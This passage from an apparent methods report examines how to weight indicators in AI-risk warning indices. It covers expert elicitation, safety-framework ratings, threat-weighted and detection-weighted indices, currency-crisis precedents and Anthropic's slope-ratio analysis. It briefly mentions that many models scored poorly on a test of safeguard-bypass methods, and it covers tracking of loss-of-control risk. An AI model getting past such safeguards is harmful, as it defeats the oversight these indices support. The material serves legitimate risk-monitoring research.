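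Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights, and they show why with a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the coin lands on each side equally often, so both deserve a weight of one half. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times as good as the second's, and the combination then gives the missing tail a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5. The same happens when a head is removed, so the weights always favor the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

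The result from the 80 per cent split is a good reply to the method of leaving out one question, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cooke devised the model he was testing. The 80 per cent split was new in the 2017 paper, and with ten calibration questions it leaves only two for the test. The older measure, which averages over all possible splits, also favours performance weights, but less strongly. They beat equal weights in 23 of 33 studies, and the probability of at least that many wins would be 0.018 if the two methods were equally likely to win.

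Estimated weights can outperform equal weights here, despite the forecast combination puzzle, because experts differ greatly in quality. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

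The main difficulty in using the classical model for a warning index is that it scores estimates of facts, whereas the weight on biology relative to cyber partly expresses how much worse one harm is than another, which has no true value to check against. A builder could ask experts to forecast next quarter's benchmark scores and give good forecasters more influence over the weights, but this assumes that skill at one task carries over to the other. The model is better suited to factual inputs, such as the probability that a given capability leads to an attack. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key decision aid in a real warning setting, the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. But an active volcano keeps producing outcomes that analysts can compare with forecasts, and they have no comparable series of outcomes for AI catastrophes.

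### Rating developers' safety frameworks

The most detailed expert weights in AI are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (revised March 2026), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers set the weights within each dimension by their own judgement of importance.

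The weights multiply down the hierarchy. Risk identification has 25 per cent of the total, and classifying known risks has 40 per cent of that. Covering the risks in the published literature has half of that, or 5 per cent of the total. A mechanism for feeding the results of adversarial testing into risk models is one level deeper and has 0.6 per cent of the total. A criterion's weight therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided its branch.

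The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent overall, with 75 per cent for governance, 54 per cent for treating risks and only 28 per cent for risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, but their methods and limitations do not include a test of the weights. As a rough test, we can use the published dimension scores and raise each dimension's weight in turn to 40 per cent, lowering the other three to 20. The median stays between about 17 and 20 per cent, so the conclusion that the policies score badly does not depend on the equal split between dimensions. The order at the top does depend on it, because OpenAI overtakes Anthropic when the extra weight goes to identifying or analysing risks. With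 a pass mark of 33 per cent, Anthropic would pass under the published weights and fail in those same two cases. This test does not change the weights within each dimension, which could matter more.

### Panels that grade without fixed weights

For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July, the Future of Life Institute gave seven independent experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned, and they could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades to get a domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33.

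The domains therefore have equal weight even though the indicators do not. If reviewers treated the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would count for 4.2 per cent of the overall score and each of the ten on information sharing for 1.7 per cent. Reviewers also have unequal influence because not all of them grade every domain. One of three reviewers in a domain has twice as much say over its score as one of six.

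Discretion lets a specialist respond to evidence that a fixed formula would miss, such as executives' power to override a safety policy that looks complete. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out what weights the reviewers used or whether those weights changed between editions. If a company's grade falls, the cause could be its conduct, the two indicators added in 2026 or a change in the reviewers' priorities. This is a serious drawback for a warning index, because a company facing a costly obligation will want to know which change triggered it.

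### Weights from how often tasks occur

Artificial Analysis uses a less subjective standard to weight its six profession indices, which measure how useful models are for particular kinds of work. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each weight reflects how often a capability appears in real tasks in that field. The firm bases its weights on a classification of work activities similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The table shows three of the indices.

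| Capability | Legal | Strategy and operations | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Multi-step office work | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 0 | 25% |
| Avoiding fabrication | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Long documents | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Using business software | 5% | 35% | 0 |

Every weight in the six indices is a multiple of 5 per cent, so the firm must have rounded the frequencies or adjusted them by judgement. The AA-Omniscience benchmark supplies both the knowledge score and the fabrication score, so it has 45 per cent of the weight in the legal index, more than any single row of the table shows.

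Frequency is a reasonable guide to how useful a model will be at work, but it leaves out how much harm an error or misuse can do. A lawyer may rarely see a model invent a case, but one invented case in a court filing can do more damage than many clumsy summaries. A warning index weighted by frequency would give almost no weight to biological weapons, because hardly anyone tries to make them.

### Eliciting the value of a warning signal

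Nobody appears to have published a formal elicitation of weights for an index of AI warning signals. The nearest work asks experts what a benchmark result implies about risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used two cyber benchmarks as indicators and recruited a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. For each level of performance on a benchmark, the experts gave their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best-guess values for the risk factors in a model of an attack. They worked in two rounds under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which experts revise their estimates after seeing what the others said.

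These estimates hold more information than a weight, which adds the same amount to the index for each step up an indicator. An expert can instead say that the first four steps add little to the risk and the fifth adds a great deal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general approach, uses separate estimates for each level because the link between capability and risk is too complex to model directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements of severity from 272 experts in other fields, also without setting index weights.

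Expert elicitation takes a lot of work. One ransomware scenario in the cyber study had ten risk factors and five levels of performance, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with an uncertainty range and a rationale. In contrast, swing weighting the four indicators in the worked example takes four scores. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts are scarce and that few know both AI development and the relevant risk domain. Some participants wanted to find out whether AI systems could stand in for human experts, while others worried that this approach was new and had little evidence behind it.

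## Weights by threat

An expert who divides 100 points between biology and cyber is judging both how bad each danger is and how reliably a rise in the indicator warns of it. Threat weights replace the first judgment with a calculation. In the simplest version, each indicator's weight is proportional to the probability of the danger it warns of times that danger's severity, measured in deaths or money.

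### Weights that track expected loss

Suppose threat i would kill Sᵢ people, and that its yearly probability rises by bᵢ for every standard deviation by which indicator i rises. Expected deaths per year are then

L(t) = L₀ + Σ bᵢSᵢzᵢ(t)

where L₀ is the expected loss when every indicator is at its baseline. This is a weighted sum, so an index that moves in step with expected loss needs the weights

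wᵢ = bᵢSᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼSⱼ

The probability in this formula is the increase per standard deviation, not the total probability. A natural pandemic may be one of the more likely ways for millions of people to die next year, but its probability hardly depends on how well AI models do on a biology test, so it should add nothing to that test's weight.

The table applies the formula to the worked example with invented probabilities and severities.

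| Indicator | Added yearly probability per standard deviation | Deaths if it happens | Added expected deaths | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general benchmarks | 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B: cyber tasks | 2% | 300 | 6 | 0.30 |
| C: biological assistance | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.50 |
| D: automation of AI research | 0.03% | 10,000 | 3 | 0.15 |

The index is 1.47 in the sixth quarter, 1.87 in the seventh and 2.87 in the eighth. The alarm therefore comes in the eighth quarter, one quarter later than under equal weights and two later than under inverse-variance weights. Weighting by threat delays the alarm in this example because half the weight is on biology, which hardly changes until the end.

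The threat-weighted index responds much more strongly to biology. C alone would set off the alarm at 4 standard deviations, compared with 8 under equal weights and 20 under inverse-variance weights. Even so, if A, B and D had stopped rising in the fourth quarter while C still jumped to 2.6 in the eighth, the index would have ended at 1.95, just below the threshold.

The formula also assumes that each standard deviation adds the same amount of probability. Suppose instead that each threat's probability doubles with each standard deviation, and that baseline expected losses are still in the ratio of 1 to 6 to 10 to 3. When all four indicators are at 2.0, expected loss is four times its baseline, so the equivalent threshold is a fourfold rise. Expected loss is 3.5 times baseline in the sixth quarter and 4.6 times in the seventh, so the alarm comes in the seventh quarter, one quarter earlier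 than under the formula, with the same estimates of harm. B causes most of the difference, because at 3.2 standard deviations its threat is about nine times as likely as at baseline.

### Severity belongs in the threshold

Threat weights don't account for how noisy each indicator is. In the worked example, a builder concerned about biological weapons puts half the weight on C, one of the two least reliable indicators. The error variance of the index is then 0.30, about three times what inverse-variance weights would give, and C's error accounts for 85 per cent of it.

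To separate the two judgments, suppose the index has to detect a single event, such as a model becoming able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. In ordinary times the readings scatter around zero with covariance matrix Σ. When the event is near, they scatter in the same way around μ, a list of how far each indicator shifts. If both distributions are normal, the logarithm of how much more likely a set of readings z is when the event is near than in ordinary times is

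μ′Σ⁻¹z − ½μ′Σ⁻¹μ

Only the first term depends on the readings, so the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The statistician Ronald Fisher derived weights of this form in 1936 for sorting flowers into species. If the indicators are uncorrelated, each indicator is weighted by its shift divided by its variance, μᵢ/σᵢ².

Severity does not appear in the weights, but it does affect the decision. Let π be the probability that the event is near before anyone looks at the readings, M the loss that a timely warning would avert, and F the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is worth sounding when the weighted sum μ′Σ⁻¹z exceeds

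½μ′Σ⁻¹μ + ln[(1 − π)F / (πM)]

Suppose the event shifts C by 2 and A by 0.5, and their variances are 1 and 0.25 respectively. Both indicators then get a weight of 2, because A's smaller variance offsets its smaller shift. If π is 1 per cent and a warning would avert 20 times the loss a false alarm causes, the threshold is 4.1. If it would avert 200 times the loss, the threshold falls to 1.8. A danger ten times as severe therefore justifies an earlier alarm, but the weights stay the same.

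The other schemes are special cases of this one. If the event shifts every indicator by the same amount and the indicators are uncorrelated, μᵢ/σᵢ² becomes 1/σᵢ², which gives inverse-variance weights. If the variances are also the same, equal weights are best, even when the indicators are correlated, as long as every pair has the same correlation. If the event is a rise in the general factor, so that each indicator shifts in proportion to its loading ℓᵢ, the formula gives the factor weights. Each scheme is right for some event, so a builder who picks one implicitly assumes how the danger will shift the indicators.

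As with correlated errors, the best weights can be negative. Suppose a cyber test shifts by one standard deviation before an attack, a general benchmark does not shift, and the two correlate at 0.5 in ordinary times. If the cyber test gets a weight of 1, the general benchmark gets −0.5. The index then measures cyber ability relative to general ability. This is sensible for detecting a specialised threat, but a higher general score lowers the index if the cyber score stays the same.

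When an index covers several threats, no single set of indicator weights is best. The rule with the lowest expected loss calculates, for each threat, how many times more likely the readings are if that threat is near than if none is. It multiplies this ratio by the threat's prior probability and avertable loss, then adds up the products. Severity therefore weights the threats, and Σ⁻¹μ weights the indicators. Weak evidence for one threat cannot cancel strong evidence for another, because no term in the sum can be negative.

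### Currency crises as a test case

Calculating μ and Σ requires knowing what the indicators did before past events. Economists have such a record for currency crises, and Graciela Kaminsky used it to build the closest thing to a detection-weighted warning index with a track record. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky 1999) examines 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries, and Kaminsky (2000) gives a revised version.

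Each indicator in her system, such as exports or the real exchange rate, gives a signal when it passes a cut-off. A signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months and as noise otherwise. If an indicator misses a share α of the months before crises and gives false signals in a share β of calm months, its noise-to-signal ratio is

ω = β / (1 − α)

Kaminsky set each cut-off at the level that minimised this ratio. Her preferred index adds up the signals, each weighted by 1/ω. The real exchange rate had the lowest ratio, 0.2, so it gets a weight of 5. It missed 73 per cent of the pre-crisis months but gave false signals in only 4 per cent of the calm months.

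The weight 1/ω is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal divided by the share of calm months with one. This is close to the best weight for detection, but an indicator that signals equally often in both kinds of month would still get a weight of 1, although it carries no information. Kaminsky solves this by dropping indicators with an ω of 1 or more. For independent signals, the ideal weight would be a logarithm that is zero when ω is 1. Her weights also ignore severity and correlations between indicators, so two indicators that track the same weakness count it twice.

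Kaminsky turned each index value into a probability of crisis by counting how often crises had followed it. A currency crisis followed within 24 months 10 per cent of the time when the weighted index was below 1, 33 per cent when it was between 5 and 7, and 96 per cent when it was above 15. The scores in the table are twice the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, and range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones.

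| Forecast of currency crises | Calm months | Months before a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability every month | 0.173 | 1.008 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.115 | 0.979 |
| Plain count of signals | 0.113 | 0.965 |
| Signals weighted by 1/ω | 0.110 | 0.862 |
| Signals weighted by 1/ω, 1996–97 | 0.188 | 0.879 |

The plain count, which weights the signals equally, is barely better than the single best indicator. The weighted index does clearly better before crises. However, every row except the last uses the data from which Kaminsky estimated the cut-offs and weights, and she gives no plain count for 1996–97. The table therefore does not show whether her weights beat equal weights on new data. Kaminsky describes the accuracy in the last row as basically similar, but the score for calm months is considerably worse.

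Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, ran a stricter test. They asked how well someone using the method in late 1996 would have foreseen the Asian crisis of 1997, and estimated the cut-offs only from data available then. With an alarm at any estimated probability above 25 per cent, there were 83 alarms in 460 monthly readings across 23 countries. A crisis followed 37 per cent of the alarms, compared with 27 per cent of all readings. The alarms covered only 31 of the 122 pre-crisis readings. The index was better than guessing by a statistically significant margin, but its overall noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the real exchange rate alone on the earlier data.

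Berg and Pattillo also found that the ratios were unstable. The table compares some of their ratios with Kaminsky's and gives the weights that follow from her rule.

| Indicator | Ratio, Kaminsky | Weight | Ratio, Berg and Pattillo | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Money supply relative to reserves | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Exports | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
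| Output | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Stock prices | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Bank deposits | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.63 | 0 |

Stock prices go from joint second place among these six to no weight at all, partly because Berg and Pattillo used a slightly different set of countries. But when they reran the method on the original 20 countries, they still found only 8 useful indicators, where Kaminsky and her co-workers had found 12. They attributed this partly to revised data and partly to crisis dates, since they could not reproduce 14 of the original 76.

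The two papers disagree about Thailand, where the Asian crisis began. Kaminsky reports that the estimated probability of a currency crisis there rose from a low of 20 per cent in 1995 to about 100 per cent in 1997. In Berg and Pattillo's reconstruction, it stayed below 17 per cent throughout 1996, while Brazil and the Philippines, neither then in crisis, were above 30 per cent. Kaminsky had added indicators since the original version, including short-term foreign debt, whose importance she says became clear in the Asian crisis, so her test on that crisis is not fully out of sample. Even with the additions, her index gave little warning for Indonesia, where the problems seem to have been in company balance sheets, which no indicator covered.

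Later assessments are similarly mixed. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended version of the system anticipated some of the 1997–98 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to the review in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, these included frequent false alarms and an inability to predict the exact timing of a crisis.

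### What could stand in for past crises

The weights are uncertain even with a record of 76 crises. The real exchange rate gave a signal in 27 per cent of pre-crisis months. If each crisis counts as one observation, the standard error of that figure is about 5 percentage points, so the weight could plausibly be between 4 and 9. With five crises, the standard error would be 20 points and the weight could be between 0 and 17.

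A short record also makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. Another model that Berg and Pattillo tested had seven coefficients, fitted to 20 countries during the Mexican crisis of 1994–95. It explained 69 per cent of the variation in how hard the crisis hit those countries. The best of several variants of the model explained 5 per cent of the variation in how countries ranked in 1997.

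AI-assisted pandemics have no such record, but index builders could use capability milestones instead and check which indicators moved before them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, whereas in 2023 they could complete only apprentice-level ones. A builder could check which public benchmarks shifted before that change. But each domain has only a few milestones, and an indicator that predicts a capability may not predict an attack.

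Smaller incidents are more common, and thousands of minor intrusions would allow a proper estimate of μ for cyber tasks if large attacks give the same signs as small ones. For biology, an index builder could run the indicators on models already shown to have dangerous abilities in controlled trials with human participants, and on models known to lack them. This would directly measure false and missed signals, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test. Where neither method is possible, experts can estimate how far each indicator would shift, as the panel in the cyber study estimated what each benchmark level implied.

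Any record of AI warnings will also have a flaw that Berg and Pattillo point out in warnings of currency crises. Governments or their creditors may respond to a signal and prevent the crisis, and the signal then counts as a false alarm. Similarly, if developers strengthen safeguards whenever a biology indicator rises, the most useful indicator could end up with the smallest weight.

### Concordia AI's risk indices

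Index builders can measure threats separately without any record of disasters, as Concordia AI's monitoring platform does with a Risk Index for each of its four domains. Each model gets a capability score from tests of dangerous skills and a safety score from tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Greater capability raises the risk, and better safeguards lower it.

An index that accounts for safety as well as capability can rank models differently from a weighted sum of capabilities. Suppose an index multiplied a model's capability by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with a capability of 80 that answers 10 per cent of them would score 8, while a weaker model with a capability of 50 that answers 60 per cent would score 30. Concordia AI's findings show the same pattern. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in every domain, while Grok's rose sharply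 for loss of control and Hunyuan's for biology. Reasoning models had much higher capability scores than other models but were about equally safe, and they made up most of the models for which no other model was both more capable and less safe.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, shows how much the highest index reached by any model so far had risen over the previous year.

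| Domain | Rise in highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

Concordia AI reports these four figures separately in its headline findings. A merged index would have risen by 34 per cent with equal weights, and by anywhere from 17 to 50 per cent with other weights. The separate indices do not measure expected loss, because they include neither the probability of an attack nor the number of people it would harm, so a 38 per cent rise in biology is not necessarily worse than a 31 per cent rise in cyber offence.

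Taking the highest index so far prevents a safe new model from hiding a dangerous one already released. But the figure can never fall, and testing more models tends to push it up, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high.

Even when the domains are separated, the tests within each one still need weights. Over the same year, the best score rose by 28 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge about cyberattacks (from 68.9 to 88.0), and by 60 per cent on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges (from 25 to 40). Results also differ between safety tests. On one biological test, 40 per cent of models refused more than four fifths of the harmful requests, but on another only 15 per cent did. The safety score therefore depends on how much each test counts.

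Lowering a model's capability score because it refuses requests is also risky when users can get round the refusals. On a test of 31 methods for bypassing safeguards, only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100. A warning index for a government should probably also report capability separately, since someone may find a way past safeguards that worked in testing.

### One danger with nearly all the weight

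Expected-loss weights can give one threat almost all the weight when it is far more severe than the others. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in a biology indicator adds a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and the same rise in a cyber indicator adds a 20 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The expected deaths are 100,000 and 200, so the biology indicator gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. If the index has a warning threshold of 2.0, the cyber indicator would have to reach about 1,000 standard deviations to trigger a warning by itself.

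This is the correct answer for an index that tracks expected deaths, and a builder who dislikes it may be tracking the wrong quantity. A stronger objection is that the weights depend on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance of a pandemic is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the biology indicator's weight falls to 83 per cent. At 0.001 per cent it falls to 33 per cent, less than cyber's. Experts could easily disagree by this much about an event with no precedent.

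Builders can limit the effect of extreme severities by capping them or putting them on a compressed scale. The table shows how each choice changes the biology indicator's weight.

| Treatment of severity | Weight on biology |
|---|---|
| Number of deaths | 99.8% |
| Deaths, capped at 100,000 | 83% |
| Deaths, capped at 10,000 | 33% |
| Square root of deaths | 83% |
| Logarithm of deaths | 10% |
| Logarithm of deaths in thousands | 100% |

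A cap makes the weights less sensitive to guesses about the worst cases, but it treats everything above the cap as equally bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an earlier version of Stelling and colleagues' study, quotes one developer's policy that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give a risk score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, the worst catastrophe can score at most four times as high as the mildest harm of equal likelihood and observability. The choice of scale therefore limits the difference to fourfold, though the harms themselves may differ ten-thousandfold.

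Logarithms are worse. On a logarithmic scale, a disaster that kills 10 million people is only 2.3 times as bad as one that kills 1,000, so the cyber indicator gets almost all the weight. Counting deaths in thousands reverses the result, because the cyberattack's 1,000 deaths become 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the attack has no severity. A change of units should not affect the weights. The square root avoids this problem because changing the units multiplies every severity by the same factor, but there is no particular reason to use a square root instead of a cube root.

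Giving each threat its own index avoids the choice, because each index can have weights suited to detecting that threat and a threshold that reflects its severity. If every indicator in the worked example has its own threshold of 2.0, general benchmarks and cyber tasks trigger alarms in the fifth quarter, and biology and AI research trigger them in the eighth. In the case where everything but biology stops rising in the fourth quarter, biology triggers its own alarm at 2.6, while the combined index ends at 1.95 and triggers no alarm.

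Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models in seven areas separately, with a yellow line in each for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one past a red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk comes down. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. A single average over the seven areas would have hidden the one area in which most models had reached the warning level. The tests covered only models available by 10 July 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. AISI also tracks chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy separately.

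Using separate indices produces more false alarms. If four indices each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent. To bring that back to 5 per cent, the builder would have to raise each threshold from about 1.6 to about 2.2 standard deviations of its index's ordinary variation, which delays every genuine warning. The builder can instead set the thresholds according to the severity of each threat, accepting more false alarms for pandemics than for minor cyberattacks.

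## How the weights move the date of an alarm

With a threshold of 2.0, the index in the worked example triggers an alarm in the sixth quarter under some weights and in the eighth under others. If the alarm required a developer to strengthen its safeguards, the developer would have to act half a year sooner under the former, on the same data. Some changes in the weights, however, don't move the date at all. How much the date moves depends on how far apart the indicators are when the alarm is triggered and how fast the index is rising then.

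### The size of the shift

Suppose a builder moves a small amount of weight, δ, from indicator j to indicator i. The index at time t then changes by δ(zᵢ(t) − zⱼ(t)), which is positive if i has the higher reading. At the alarm date, T, the index equals the threshold. The threshold has not changed, so a change in the date has to offset the change in the index. In a short time ΔT the index rises by about I′(T) × ΔT, where I′(T) is its rate of climb. Setting the sum of the two changes to zero gives

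ΔT ≈ −δ(zᵢ(T) − zⱼ(T)) / I′(T)

With equal weights, the index in the worked example is 1.80 in the sixth quarter and 2.20 in the seventh. If it rises in a straight line between them, it reaches 2.0 halfway, at 6.5. At that point general benchmarks (A) are at 2.6, biological assistance (C) is at 0.8, and the index is rising by 0.4 a quarter. Moving 0.1 of weight from A to C should therefore delay the crossing by 0.1 × 1.8 / 0.4, or 0.45 of a quarter. The new weights give an index of 1.62 in the sixth quarter and 2.02 in the seventh, so the crossing comes at 6.95, which matches the estimate.

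The table gives the shift for every pair of indicators when 0.1 of weight moves from one to the other.

| Weight moves | Gap between the two readings | Shift in crossing, quarters |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.4 | 0.10 earlier |
| D to C | −0.8 | 0.20 later |
| A to D | −1.0 | 0.25 later |
| B to D | −1.4 | 0.35 later |
| A to C | −1.8 | 0.45 later |
| B to C | −2.2 | 0.55 later |

Shifting weight between cyber tasks and biological assistance could move the date the index crosses the alarm threshold by seven weeks, because those two indicators differ most. Shifting weight between general benchmarks and cyber tasks could move it by only nine days.

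If the builder checks the alarm only once a quarter, its date changes less smoothly with the weights. After the move of 0.1 from A to C, the index is still 2.02 in the seventh quarter, so the alarm date does not change. If the builder had moved 0.12, the index would have been 1.98 and the alarm would have come three months later.

Builders often raise one weight and shrink all the others in proportion. The formula then becomes

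ΔT ≈ −δ(zᵢ(T) − c) / ((1 − wᵢ) × I′(T))

where c is the threshold. An indicator that is above the threshold when the alarm sounds brings the alarm forward if it gets more weight, and one below the threshold delays it. Giving C an extra 0.1 in this way delays the crossing by 0.4 of a quarter.

Both formulas assume a small change in the weights. For the move from equal weights to the threat weights, they predict a delay of 0.83 quarters, but the actual delay is 0.63 because the index rises faster when C jumps in the eighth quarter. The formulas fail completely when the index stalls. Suppose again that everything except C stops rising in the fourth quarter. C reaches 2.6 in the eighth quarter, while the other three stay at an average of 1.27. If those three share the remaining weight equally, C needs a weight of at least 0.55 for the index to reach 2.0. With a lower weight, there is no alarm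 within the eight quarters.

### Alarm dates under the five schemes

The earlier sections derived weights for the worked example under each scheme and compared the five resulting indices with a threshold of 2.0. That comparison is not quite fair, because some of the indices are noisier than others. An index that puts half its weight on a noisy indicator can exceed 2.0 by chance more easily than one that relies on precise indicators.

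The index's typical error, s, is the square root of its error variance, Σ wᵢ²vᵢ. It is 0.32 under inverse-variance weights and 0.54 under threat weights, so a threshold of 2.0 is 6.3 typical errors above baseline for the inverse-variance index and 3.7 for the threat-weighted index. If every true value were at baseline and the errors were normal, noise alone would push the inverse-variance index over the threshold about once in 8 billion readings and the threat-weighted index about once in 8,500. Changing the weights while keeping the threshold fixed therefore also changes the false-alarm rate, and both changes affect the alarm date.

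To isolate the effect of the weights, we can set every scheme's threshold at the same number of typical errors. Under equal weights, the threshold of 2.0 is 5.06 typical errors, so each scheme's threshold becomes 5.06 × s, where s is that scheme's typical error.

| Weights | Typical error, s | Alarm at 2.0 | Matched threshold | Alarm at matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance | 0.32 | Q6 | 1.60 | Q5 |
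| Factor | 0.36 | Q6 | 1.80 | Q6 |
| Equal | 0.40 | Q7 | 2.00 | Q7 |
| Expert | 0.40 | Q7 | 2.04 | Q7 |
| Threat | 0.54 | Q8 | 2.75 | Q8 |

Matching the thresholds, instead of using a common one, makes the weights look more important. The alarms now span four quarters, from the fifth to the eighth, instead of three. With interpolated crossings, the gap between the earliest and latest schemes doubles from 1.7 quarters to 3.4.

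This happens because A and B are both the earliest indicators to rise and the most precise. Weights that favour them raise the index sooner and also justify a lower threshold. If the precise indicators had risen late, matching would have narrowed the gap.

The accuracy of the matched thresholds depends on the error variances used to set them. If C were as precise as A, the threat-weighted index would need a threshold of 1.99 instead of 2.75 and would cross it about 0.75 quarters sooner. The method also counts only false alarms caused by measurement error. An index may cross its threshold because of a real surge in ability that turns out to be harmless. Guarding against that would require setting each threshold from the false alarms that each set of weights would have produced in the past.

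### A bend in Anthropic's index

The alarms so far have depended on the level of an index, but the best-documented real case depends on how fast an index rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, to help judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets the threshold for this at AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

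Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's model to scores from about 300 AI models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the AI models are in Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and kept only the models that set a new high. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index is climbing twice as fast as before.

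Ho and colleagues, who developed this method, estimated the breakpoint from the data. Anthropic instead tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and got ratios of later to earlier slope from 1.86 to 4.3. The policy's threshold lies inside that range. Moving the breakpoint one model later, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, barely changed the earlier slope (15.5 to 15.7 points a year) but raised the later slope from 28.8 to 67.4.

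A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the index rose by b points a year until the breakpoint, that the newest model came a time t after it, and that this model scores e points above the old trend. If the second line starts where the first ends and runs to the newest model, the ratio is

r = 1 + e / (b × t)

The same excess looks like a much sharper acceleration when divided by a shorter time. About four and a half months passed between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but only two between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

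The choice of benchmarks also affects the ratio, but by changing e. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a few days after Mythos Preview, it fitted a trend of about 13.6 points a year to the models up to Opus 4.6 and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend. Anthropic later refitted the index with different benchmarks and gave Mythos Preview a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 points below its estimate to 3.9 above. If we apply that interval to the excess, the formula gives these rough ratios.

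| Excess over trend, points | Break 4½ months earlier | Break 2 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (low end) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5.8 (estimate) | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 9.7 (high end) | 2.9 | 5.3 |

Only the breakpoint changes across a row, and only the benchmarks change down a column. The two effects are similar in size. With the break at Opus 4.6, the ratio is above 2 whichever benchmarks are included, but with the break at Opus 4.5, whether it passes 2 depends on the benchmarks. The calculation is crude because changing the benchmarks would also change the earlier models' scores, and therefore the trend.

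An alarm based on slope is far more sensitive to weights than one based on level. The index rises by about 13.6 points a year, so if a different choice of benchmarks raised the newest model's score by one point, a level alarm would come about four weeks earlier. The same change would raise the slope ratio by 0.44 with the later breakpoint and 0.20 with the earlier one. Rapid progress keeps the date of a level alarm stable, but it does little to stabilize a ratio calculated over a few months.

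### How far Anthropic tested the benchmarks

The main way to change the weights in an IRT index is to choose different benchmarks. Anthropic calls this choice its greatest uncertainty and says that a different but reasonable selection could emphasize or downplay the strengths of Mythos Preview. It used the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is itself a selection.

The company calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covered 95 per cent of the results. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio held up. Finally, it ran a "walk-forward" analysis, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

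The random refits probably understate the uncertainty. Each one shares four fifths of its benchmarks with the full set, so its score stays close to the full estimate. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items gives a spread only half as wide as the real sampling error, and statisticians double the spread to correct for this. Anthropic does not mention a correction. If the AECI behaves roughly like an average, its intervals of about four points either side should be nearer eight. Even the wider intervals would not account for a bias in the pool as a whole. If most of the tracked benchmarks test coding, almost every random sample of them will also be mostly coding benchmarks.

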